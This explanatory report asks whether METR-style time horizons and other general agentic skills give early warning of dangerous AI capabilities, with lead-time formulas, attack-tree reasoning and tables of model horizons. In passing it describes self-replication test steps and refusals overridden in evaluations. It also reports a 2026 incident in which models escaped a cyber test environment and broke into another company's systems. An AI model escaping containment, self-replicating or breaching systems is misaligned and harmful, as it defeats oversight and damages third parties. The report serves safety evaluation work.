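# General Agentic Skills as Early Warning of AI Hazards

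## What is tracked and what counts as an early warning

Companies that build large AI models, and the public institutes that check their work, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. They can write a separate test for each kind of harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They can also measure a few general skills on ordinary work and treat the result as a sign of risk in several areas at once. The general score might rise before scores on the separate tests do, which would give people time to prepare. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer may differ by kind of harm.

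Agentic skills are the general abilities an AI system needs to work by itself, mainly autonomy, completing long tasks and using tools competently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model that developers have equipped with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal with little human help. Developers use the term "scaffolding" for these tools and the code that connects them to the model.

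### Agentic skills in one ordinary task

When a company's web server stops working, a chatbot can suggest likely causes for a person to act on, while an agent with access to the machine can attempt the repair itself. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, included a task like this in its example evaluation protocol of March 2024, among tasks that take a skilled person between 15 minutes and an hour.

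The model needs tool use from the first command, because it has to read log files, edit a configuration file and restart a service through a text terminal. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The model writes out an action, a scaffolding program runs it on a virtual machine, and the program then adds the action and its outcome to the text the model receives for the next step. A model that knows a lot about servers still fails at tool use if it misreads an error message.

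The agent needs autonomy when its first idea turns out to be wrong. If the restart does nothing because the disk is full, for example, the agent has to drop its diagnosis, find another and decide when the job is done, with nobody there to point out the problem. Task length matters because errors accumulate. An hour of skilled work contains many steps that depend on one another, and a file deleted early on can spoil everything after it. Evaluators express this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may finish the repair in five minutes.

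The repair harms nobody, but an intruder on someone else's server does much the same things as the repairer. A score on many such tasks can therefore be read as a sign of danger, and it becomes a general indicator only when someone reads it that way.

### The hazard domains and their tests

A hazard domain is a class of severe harm with its own requirements, and a hazard test evaluates ability in one domain. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew up an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Long-horizon planning was among the nine, along with cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation. They left out generically useful skills such as browsing the internet, though they acknowledged that these might matter. A general indicator uses planning and the omitted skills to gauge the other capabilities on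 the list.

In the usual short test for cyber attack, the agent must find and exploit a software flaw. The longer test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must chain many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a range with nine "flags", snippets of text that an agent reaches only by completing successive parts of an attack.

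Tests for biological and chemical weapons focus more on knowledge. The AI Security Institute asks a model more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, and has it write laboratory protocols, which graders score out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks an essential component. Another kind of test measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. In one such test, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for a group that used only the internet.

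To test for automated AI research, the evaluators give the model part of a research engineer's job. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's co-founder Beth Barnes gives the example of making a trained model run more efficiently, by as much as a top engineer could manage in a day. Such tasks are hard to get right. An engineer from the AI company Anthropic who tried one scored nothing after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed.

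Self-replication tests separately measure the steps an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet. In RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's suite, an agent attempts simplified versions of passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power, installing a model on it and keeping access. In persuasion tests, volunteers talk with a model, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of a control group. Each repetition needs new volunteers, so these tests are slow and expensive.

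General scores and most hazard tests measure a model's ability, not its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Kinniment and colleagues even overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan, and the agent usually carried on. A warning from such tests is therefore about what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm and had found a way past its training.

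### Where the idea came from

The practice grew out of a narrower worry about what Kinniment and colleagues named autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an agent's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve its own software on new machines, and change strategy when one fails. In 2023 METR, called ARC Evals for most of that year, tested for this ability by building four agents on the language models GPT-4 and Claude and giving them twelve tasks, from searching a computer's files for a password to stealing a consenting student's login with a phishing email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and tailored the email to them.

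METR's protocol of the following March widened the target to any system able to carry out substantive harmful tasks end to end "without humans being the bottleneck". Such a system could cause harm without escaping or forming harmful aims of its own, for example if a thief copied it and instructed it to do damage.

Barnes gave Filan two reasons for starting with autonomy. First, the earliest serious threats probably involve autonomy, because a model that can gather resources, copy itself and share notes among the copies could do great damage at a level of skill where a confined model could not. Second, once a model can put more effort into drawing out its own abilities than the evaluators did, their failure to get help with a bioweapon from it is only weak evidence that it can't provide that help.

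These are good reasons to track autonomy, both as a danger in itself and as something that makes other dangers worse, but they don't show that an autonomy score predicts ability in chemistry or persuasion. Using the score that way became tempting because the tasks turned out to measure a fairly broad ability. METR conceded in its 2024 guide to the task suite that the tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and measured something more like the ability to do professional engineering and research unaided.

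### Leading indicators, lead time and alarms

Economists classify this kind of signal by when it changes relative to the event of interest. A leading indicator changes before the event, as the ten series in the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index have tended to turn down before American recessions. A coincident indicator, such as real national output, changes during the event, and a lagging indicator, such as the average length of unemployment, changes afterwards.

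For AI, the event is the arrival of a hazardous capability, such as the first model able to take over a defended company network on its own. The alarm level is the value of the indicator at which someone has agreed in advance to act, and the lead time is the time from the alarm to the event. If models pass an alarm level of eight hours in March and the capability arrives in September, the lead time is six months. If the capability had arrived in January, the lead time would be minus two months. A false alarm occurs when the indicator passes the alarm level but no hazardous capability follows within the period that matters. A missed alarm occurs when the capability arrives while the indicator is still below the alarm level. Lowering the alarm level gives longer lead times and fewer missed alarms, but more false alarms.

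"Arrival" also needs a definition, because a capability may appear first in a closed model, which its developer can guard, and only later in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the performance on cyber tasks of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A warning that seems late for the closed model may still come in time for the open-weight one.

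### Three claims that are easily confused

People who call a general score an early warning may mean one of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the score correlates with hazard scores across models, that it changes before they do, or that it changes early enough for people to act.

Correlation is the easiest to obtain, because nearly all scores rise as models improve. Four hypothetical models released six months apart might have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a network-attack test. Each doubling of the horizon comes with a 20-point gain on the test, so the two measures track each other perfectly. But if attacks become dangerous at a 40% success rate, the second model is already dangerous, and a warning set at a four-hour horizon would come only with the third model, six months later.

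Setting the alarm at one hour instead would give exactly the same notice as setting one at 20% on the attack test, which requires no general score. The general score is useful as a leading indicator only where it adds information that the hazard test does not yet provide, for instance because every current model fails the hazard test completely.

A correlation could also be hard to interpret. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that she wanted someone to find out how closely performance on tasks written for one threat correlates with performance on those written for another. She suspected that many of the tasks might mostly test whether a model can "put one foot in front of the other". If so, the scores would correlate because the tasks are similar, which would be weaker support for the indicator than a correlation across hazards that really differ.

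Research on financial crises offers a standard for judging whether a warning leaves time to act. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2014) argue that an indicator should be judged by the decision the policymaker faces. They turn the policymaker's needs, including timing and stability, into statistical criteria. Both needs also apply to warnings about AI. METR designed its protocol to take a small team about a month, and advised that the usual response to a worrying score should be to pause and build more thorough tests. A warning that came only four weeks ahead would therefore leave no time to strengthen safeguards. METR also saw large swings in success when it reran the same agent on the same task, so a single score near the alarm level is weak evidence of whether the agent has reached it.

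A warning that comes after a capability has emerged still has some value. Barnes pointed out that harm may not follow immediately, and that people can still act if they get a clear signal soon after the capability appears.

### The case for one indicator

The first reason to test general agentic skills is cost. Testing takes a month's work and a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, and one set of results can inform decisions about several hazards. Contractors can build and check ordinary computer tasks, which need no wet laboratory or volunteers. Hazard tests, by contrast, need scarce specialists, and when the real act would be a crime, evaluators have to invent a legal substitute.

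A general score can also be continuous. METR wanted an evenly spaced measure instead of a single pass mark so that people could plot it against time or computing power, extend the line, and state a safety margin in the same units. With only a pass mark, a developer can't tell how close a model is to the threshold until the model crosses it.

The argument most relevant to early warning is the floor effect, the loss of information when a model passes almost none of the tasks in a test. Two models of quite different strength can then look alike. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on eleven of the AI Security Institute's self-replication evaluations; by summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. Ordinary tasks can range from a minute or two to weeks, so some are always within a model's reach and others beyond it. The short tasks are necessary for this. In late 2023 the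 best models also completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks lasting an hour or more, and only shorter tasks could have distinguished them.

Low success rates can rise quickly. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success was still low on the second and third of the nine flags in the cyber range. By spring 2026, the AI Security Institute had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

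### The case against

Some harms require little autonomy from the model because a person supplies it. METR acknowledges in its protocol that its autonomy score would not capture advice that lets many more people create an engineered pandemic, or an extraordinarily persuasive model that is poor at using a computer. METR prioritized autonomy because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to have fairly general skills. Even if that expectation is correct, it doesn't apply to models that contribute to harm only by advising people.

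The institute's figures show that the two kinds of ability do not always advance together. At the start of 2024, models beat biology PhD holders on its open-ended questions for the first time, within months of the finding that they could almost never finish hour-long software tasks. Answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, but anyone tracking only the length of software tasks that models could finish would have seen little sign of their expert-level performance in biology.

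The other objection is that one number hides an uneven profile. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" and consider them difficult to assess with a single metric. For example, a system that solves graduate-level science problems may miscount the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task. The invented success rates in METR's protocol illustrate the difficulty. The protocol's scoring rule reduces each column below to a single horizon in hours.

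| Time the task takes a skilled person | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| **Overall horizon** | **8.2 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

A warning threshold of four hours would flag the steady model but not the uneven one, although only the uneven model ever finishes a task of more than 16 hours. Tasks in this longest band include METR's example of writing a worm and turning a network into a botnet, a set of hijacked machines under one controller. METR says to treat the overall score as misleading for a profile like this.

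## Working out which skills each hazard requires

Which of the two models in METR's example is more dangerous depends on what the harm requires. The uneven model sometimes finishes tasks of more than 64 hours, so it is the bigger worry if an attack needs one very long piece of unaided work, while the steady model is the bigger worry if the attack needs many shorter tasks done reliably. An evaluator therefore has to start from the harm. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described the method as working backwards from real-world events, through a story of how something very bad might happen, to experiments that someone can run.

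### From a hazard to its routes

Security engineers have long broken attacks down in this way, using diagrams called attack trees. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) traces these back to work by Schneier in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches divide it into smaller and smaller steps. Wherever the tree branches, the attacker must complete either all of the smaller steps or any one of them, depending on the branch.

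*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal a notebook that contains it or intercept transactions and break their weak encryption. In the attack tree, each of these is a "minimal attack", a set of steps that reaches the goal and all of which are necessary. The equivalent for a hazard is a route to harm, which is one set of skills and resources that together suffice.

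Mapping real hazards to the skills they require takes much more work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks to identify seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They divided attacks into standard phases, from reconnaissance through delivery, exploitation and remote control of the victim's machines to final actions such as stealing data. Then they used expert estimates and records of past breaches to find the bottlenecks, the phases that give attackers the most trouble, and chose 50 test challenges to match. They concluded that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access.

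The skill that limits an AI system is the last one it learns of those a hazard requires, even if people find that skill easy. It may therefore differ from the bottleneck for human attackers. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, but a model might learn to do it before it learns to stay unnoticed in a network for a week.

Company policies often map hazards to skills in less detail. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta tests whether a model can uniquely enable one essential part of a path to catastrophe, and looks for remaining barriers only if the model can. The review recommends that Meta identify the individual steps of each path more precisely. Without knowing those steps, nobody can tell which missing skill is preventing the catastrophe.

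### When a hazard arrives

Let r stand for a route to the hazard, and S(r) for the set of skills that route r requires. Let t(s) be the date on which models first perform skill s well enough for the route, and T the date on which the hazardous capability arrives. Then:

T = min over routes r of ( max over skills s in S(r) of t(s) )

The maximum inside the brackets is the arrival date of the limiting skill, because a route stays closed while any of its skills is missing. The minimum outside the brackets is the date the first route opens, because one open route is enough for the harm. Suppose attackers learn to intercept transactions in month 2, to break the encryption in month 6 and to steal notebooks in month 9. The electronic route opens in month 6, and would do so even if attackers learned to intercept transactions sooner. The notebook route opens in month 9, so the PIN code becomes vulnerable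 in month 6.

Copae and colleagues list the same rule for the minimum skill an attack requires. Someone skilled enough for the hardest step can manage the easier ones, so only the hardest step counts. Financial costs, by contrast, add up, because a thief has to pay for every step. The rule for skill also applies to arrival dates. Models acquire different abilities in parallel, so the date depends only on the last ability to arrive.

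The formula rests on two simplifying assumptions, that each skill is either present or absent and that all the skills on a route are available together once the last one arrives. The second assumption is less demanding than it looks because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, a user can personally supply an ability the model lacks or outsource that part to hired workers or other AI systems.

Analysts can use probabilities instead of treating each skill as either present or absent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts judge how much a given benchmark score raises an attacker's chance of success with each required tactic, and a simulation combines their estimates into an overall risk. This is more realistic, but multiplying probabilities across many phases compounds small errors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports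 two estimates of how often a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would complete one kind of cyber attack. Multiplying the phases gave 0.084, while evidence from attempts at the whole chain gave 0.60, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Modest misjudgements could produce it, since in a chain of seven phases, a 70% chance at each gives 8% overall and a 93% chance at each gives 60%. Breaking a hazard into steps is therefore useful for identifying what it requires, but unreliable for estimating how likely it is.

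### Three outcomes for an alarm on long tasks

Suppose evaluators set an alarm to sound when models reach a time horizon shorter than the harm requires. Let A be the month the alarm sounds, L the month models reach the required horizon, and D the month they acquire the last specialised skill the hazard requires. For a route where a model works alone, T is the later of L and D, and the lead time is T − A.

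If models already have the specialised skills when they reach the required horizon, long-task skill is the limiting factor and T equals L. The alarm then goes off before the hazard arises, because a growing horizon passes the alarm's lower level before the hazard's higher one. Advocates of a general indicator have this case in mind.

If a specialised skill is still missing at that point, T equals D. The lead time is then L − A plus a further wait of D − L, and measuring the horizon gives no information about the length of that wait. Suppose the alarm sounds in month 4, models reach the required horizon in month 12, and the missing skill arrives in month 30. For a year and a half, people would see models well past the supposed danger level with no new capability for harm. They might reasonably call the alarm false and relax the precautions, at a time when they could learn how long they had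 left only by testing for the missing skill. METR recognised the need for such detail in its 2024 protocol and hoped to replace the single score with separate levels for abilities such as social engineering and software development.

The remaining possibility is a different route that needs no long-task skill. If it opens in month B, before L and D have both passed, then T equals B and the lead time is B − A. B doesn't depend on the horizon, so the lead may be long, short or negative, and measuring the horizon more accurately doesn't help.

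### How much notice the alarm gives

Where long-task skill is limiting, a short calculation gives the lead time. Let H(t) be the longest time horizon of any model in month t, and d the number of months it takes to double. With steady growth, H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d). Going from the alarm level to the required level then takes as many doublings as the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, so:

lead time = d × log2(required horizon ÷ alarm horizon)

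METR's protocol gives 8 hours as the typical length of its "day-long" tasks and 32 hours for its "week-long" ones. If a harm requires a 32-hour horizon and the alarm is set at 8 hours, the horizon has to double twice after the alarm before the harm becomes possible. That gives 8 months of warning time if the horizon doubles every four months, or 14 months if it doubles every seven.

The absolute levels drop out, so an alarm at 1 hour for a requirement of 4 hours would give exactly the same notice. What matters is the ratio, and here the required horizon is the weak point, because evaluators can measure the alarm horizon but have to guess the other. METR admitted in 2024 that it was unsure which capabilities various harmful activities require. It did not know, for example, whether a few narrow abilities would let an AI system double the pace of AI progress or whether the system would have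 to automate the whole research process. The consequences for an 8-hour alarm look like this:

| Horizon the route really requires | Lead if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Lead if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | −4 months | −7 months |
| 8 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 7 months |
| 32 hours | 8 months | 14 months |
| 64 hours | 12 months | 21 months |

Overestimating the skill level a hazard requires by a factor of two shortens the warning by one doubling time. With faster progress, the same error removes fewer months, but the whole warning period is also shorter. A planner who expects 14 months to prepare, based on past growth, has only 8 if the doubling time falls to four months just as the warning is given.

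### An invented case in which the alarm comes late

One example of a hazard is breaking into a well-defended company network. A model might do this alone, or it might advise a skilled intruder. In this example, the dates below are invented and the horizon doubles every four months.

| Skill | Month models acquire it | Model working alone | Intruder with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining unfamiliar software | 1 | Required | Required |
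| Finding a usable flaw | 3 | Required | Required |
| Working unaided for 32 hours | 12 | Required | Supplied by the intruder |
| **Month the route opens** | | **12** | **3** |

The hazard arrives in month 3, when its first route opens. Models pass the 8-hour alarm level in month 4, so the lead time is 3 − 4 = −1 month. An evaluator who had considered only the autonomous route, which opens two doublings after the alarm level, in month 12, would have expected eight months' notice.

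An alarm set at a 4-hour horizon would have sounded in month 0 and given three months' notice, but only by luck. If models had learned both skills on the advised route half a year sooner, the same alarm would have been late again, even though the horizon was unchanged. A test of flaw-finding measures the skill that opened the advised route. Advice on making an engineered pandemic, which METR left out of its autonomy score, may be a real counterpart to that route.

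### The actor's distance to harm

The intruder's route in this example requires the same skills from the model as the model's own route, except for one that a person supplies. What a model must be able to do therefore depends on who is using it. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes this as an actor's distance to harm. A "gate" is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A "ladder" is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Nearly every actor already has part of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be.

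The formula gives each actor a separate arrival date. The evaluator removes from S(r) the skills the actor already has, then takes the latest arrival date among those that remain. For the network attack, a novice who can contribute nothing must wait until month 12, while the skilled intruder waits only until month 3. The same 8-hour alarm is eight months early for the novice and a month late for the intruder, although both use the same models.

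Some hazards require resources that a model cannot supply. Musheno's example is uranium enrichment, which a model can explain without providing centrifuges or fissile material. Better models won't give an ordinary person those resources, so this route stays closed to them. A state with scientists, industry and civilian reactors already has many of them, and Musheno cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower the remaining barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for such states. At the other extreme, the actor can be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, completing many of the required steps without human help.

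The skills a hazard requires therefore depend on the actor. CSIS recommends that an evaluation state the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model eases, and the human and physical constraints that remain. It should also record any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

The min-max model does not capture speed and scale well. A capable criminal group can already break into networks, so it needs no further skills from AI, and the hazard's arrival date does not depend on AI progress. Yet an AI model that let the group attack a thousand companies instead of ten would matter a great deal. Rodriguez and colleagues call this "throughput uplift", as distinct from "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Arrival dates capture capability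 uplift much better. To use them for throughput uplift, an evaluator would have to define the hazard by its scale, such as a thousand break-ins within a month, and work out the required skills again.

### Whether the warning skills come first

Any alarm of this kind depends on evaluators seeing certain precursor capabilities before a dangerous capability appears. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursors strictly, as "but for" skills without which a certain harmful action is impossible. It proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of these skills, which could then serve as the last red lines before the dangerous capabilities.

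Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that nobody can currently justify this assumption. They note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between precursor and danger wide enough for evaluators to notice the precursor before the danger arrives.

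The gap between the alarm and the requirement may be too short for the testing schedule. With the 8-hour alarm, the 32-hour requirement and a four-month doubling time, the gap lasts eight months. A developer that tests every six months could discover almost six months late that the alarm threshold had been crossed, and would then have little more than two months left.

There may also be no gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a third factor could produce both at once, or that a breakthrough could skip the expected order. Better elicitation could have the same effect without any new training. In one test, evaluators first got GPT-4 Turbo to exploit a common type of software flaw 5% of the time. Others then built new scaffolding, and the same model succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and every time when allowed several. An improvement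 of that size could take a model past both the alarm level and the danger level at once.

The most serious risk for a general indicator is that the precursor skill was never necessary for the hazard. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, warns that an unanticipated alternative path to the dangerous task would defeat a test built on the expected path. In the min-max model, a skill is necessary for a hazard only if every route to the hazard includes it. No step in the PIN example is necessary, because the two minimal attacks share no steps. Long-task skill is necessary for a hazard only if nobody can find a route in which a person does the long task. People can check only the routes they have thought of, and an AI system acting by itself might find others.

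Barnett and Thiergart grant that some orderings are predictable. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But they object that no method can establish such an order in general. One reply, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), is to treat test results as lower bounds on ability and keep a conservative safety margin, which means a lower alarm level in the lead-time formula. The lower level protects against a narrow gap or weak elicitation, but not against a route to the hazard that bypasses the skill.

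The objection also applies much more to the absence of an alarm than to an alarm. If precursors can arrive late or not at all, their absence is poor evidence that a model is safe, and developers should not rely on it. But when models pass the alarm level, people still learn that one requirement on at least one known route to the hazard is close to being met. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluations can mark the latest point at which someone must act.

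Experimental evidence on whether precursors appear before the skills they predict comes only from inside small models. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, a language model's ability to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier occurrence of it. The precursor was an internal component that attends to the previous word or word fragment. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the time at which this component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of about 15% of the training time. A threshold on the model's overall prediction error had the same correlation but was almost useless as a warning, because its lead was only about a twentieth as long.

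Howe then designed an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for another purpose, and trained ten models on it that could not acquire induction. The precursor formed in all ten, so every alarm was false. A long time horizon could cause a false alarm in the same way if the model lacks a specialised skill that the hazard requires. A rule that also required an early behavioural sign of copying gave no false alarms on these runs, and still gave warning well before induction in models that did acquire it. Howe could build that rule because researchers already knew the mechanism behind induction. For capabilities such as breaking into a defended network, an evaluator has only the list of required skills.

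## Measuring autonomy, task length and tool use

Many routes to harm require an AI to work for a long time without help, so an early warning based on that ability needs a measurement that evaluators can repeat across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the most widely used one, METR's time horizon.

### From tasks to hours

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, Witkin counts 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take roughly a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check each task's result.

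A long task also has to be a single piece of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault, counts as one long task.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The professionals have never seen the project before, and METR compares their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Where METR has no reliable human time, as is usual for long tasks, it uses an expert's estimate.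 In January it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR then chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

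Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. In the form that METR (2026) set out in March, the curve amounts to:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

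horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 16 hours and β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of four hours, a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes and a 20% horizon of 64 hours.

These numbers describe one model, and which number matters depends on the risk being considered. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people can't judge reliability from a graph drawn at a 50% success rate. He is right about ordinary business use, because a company can't hand its work to a system that fails half the time. But an attacker who can discard failed attempts needs much less reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If errors make two tasks in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model can't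 reach 99%.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Current values and doubling times

METR's 50% horizons for a series of leading models have risen from minutes to more than a working day in about three years. The dates below are release dates, except for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is listed under May 2026, when METR added it to its chart.

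| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

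The first four rows come from METR's January release, before a March correction that removed an unintended penalty from METR's regression and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart. The Mythos Preview figures come from a report by The Decoder, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises.

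METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In the earlier example, where the alarm is set at 8 hours and the harm requires 32, those rates give about 13, 9 and 6 months of notice.

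On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are in line with the earlier ones. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, is 1.7 doublings, or about one every four months.

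A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and AI difficulty to be nonlinear. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from the spring of 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes that December. The 89-day doubling time therefore includes some models whose horizons were growing through this easier range, so it may overstate how fast horizons grow beyond it.

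The choice of tasks affects the length of the measured time horizon more than its growth rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a collection of unusual machine-learning problems and finds that horizons double about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on those problems, three times METR's figure, and GPT-5 has one of 14.5 hours, four times METR's. An alarm set at an 8-hour horizon would have gone off in April 2025 on the WeirdML problems, with OpenAI's o4-mini, but ten months later, in February 2026, on METR's suite. METR has found similar exponential growth at different horizon lengths in other fields, and cyber attack tasks have their own time horizons.

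### The scoring rule of 2024

METR's example protocol of March 2024 reached a number of hours by a simpler method. It sorted tasks into levels, with level 0 covering 1 to 4 minutes and each later level covering tasks four times as long, up to level 6 at 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rate within each level and adds the averages to get a total, L. The horizon in hours is then:

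H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's hypothetical models succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4, and fails all longer tasks. These rates add up to 3.34, and raising 4 to that power gives about 103 minutes, so H is 1.7 hours. The rates of the uneven model in the table near the start add up to 3.7, so its H is 169 minutes, or 2.8 hours.

The two scores are 0.7 of a doubling apart, or about three months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Yet the model at 1.7 hours never finishes a week-long task, while the uneven model, at 2.8 hours, finishes a fifth of month-long tasks. The formula gives little weight to success on month-long tasks. If the uneven model failed all of them, L would fall from 3.7 to 3.5 and its horizon from 2.8 hours to 2.1. An extra 20 percentage points of success on tasks of a few minutes would fully offset that loss.

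That exchange is reasonable for someone who wants an assistant, but it makes little sense for someone worried about rare successes, because failures on small jobs don't undo a month-long attack that worked. An attacker with a 20% chance on each attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries and 89% in ten, provided the attempts are independent, failures have little consequence and the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. The GPT-5 results suggest that attempts are often not independent. The 20% might mean that the model always succeeds at the same fifth of the tasks, in which case choosing a suitable target would help the attacker but trying again wouldn't.

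The logistic curve has the same problem. Both models complete half of the tasks that take one to four hours, so their 50% horizons are similar. But the 80% horizon is around half an hour for the model that never finishes a week-long task and a few minutes for the uneven one. A cautious evaluator who used the 80% horizon would therefore rank the uneven model as safer. Success rates for each task length, along with the longest tasks each model has ever finished, would show the difference.

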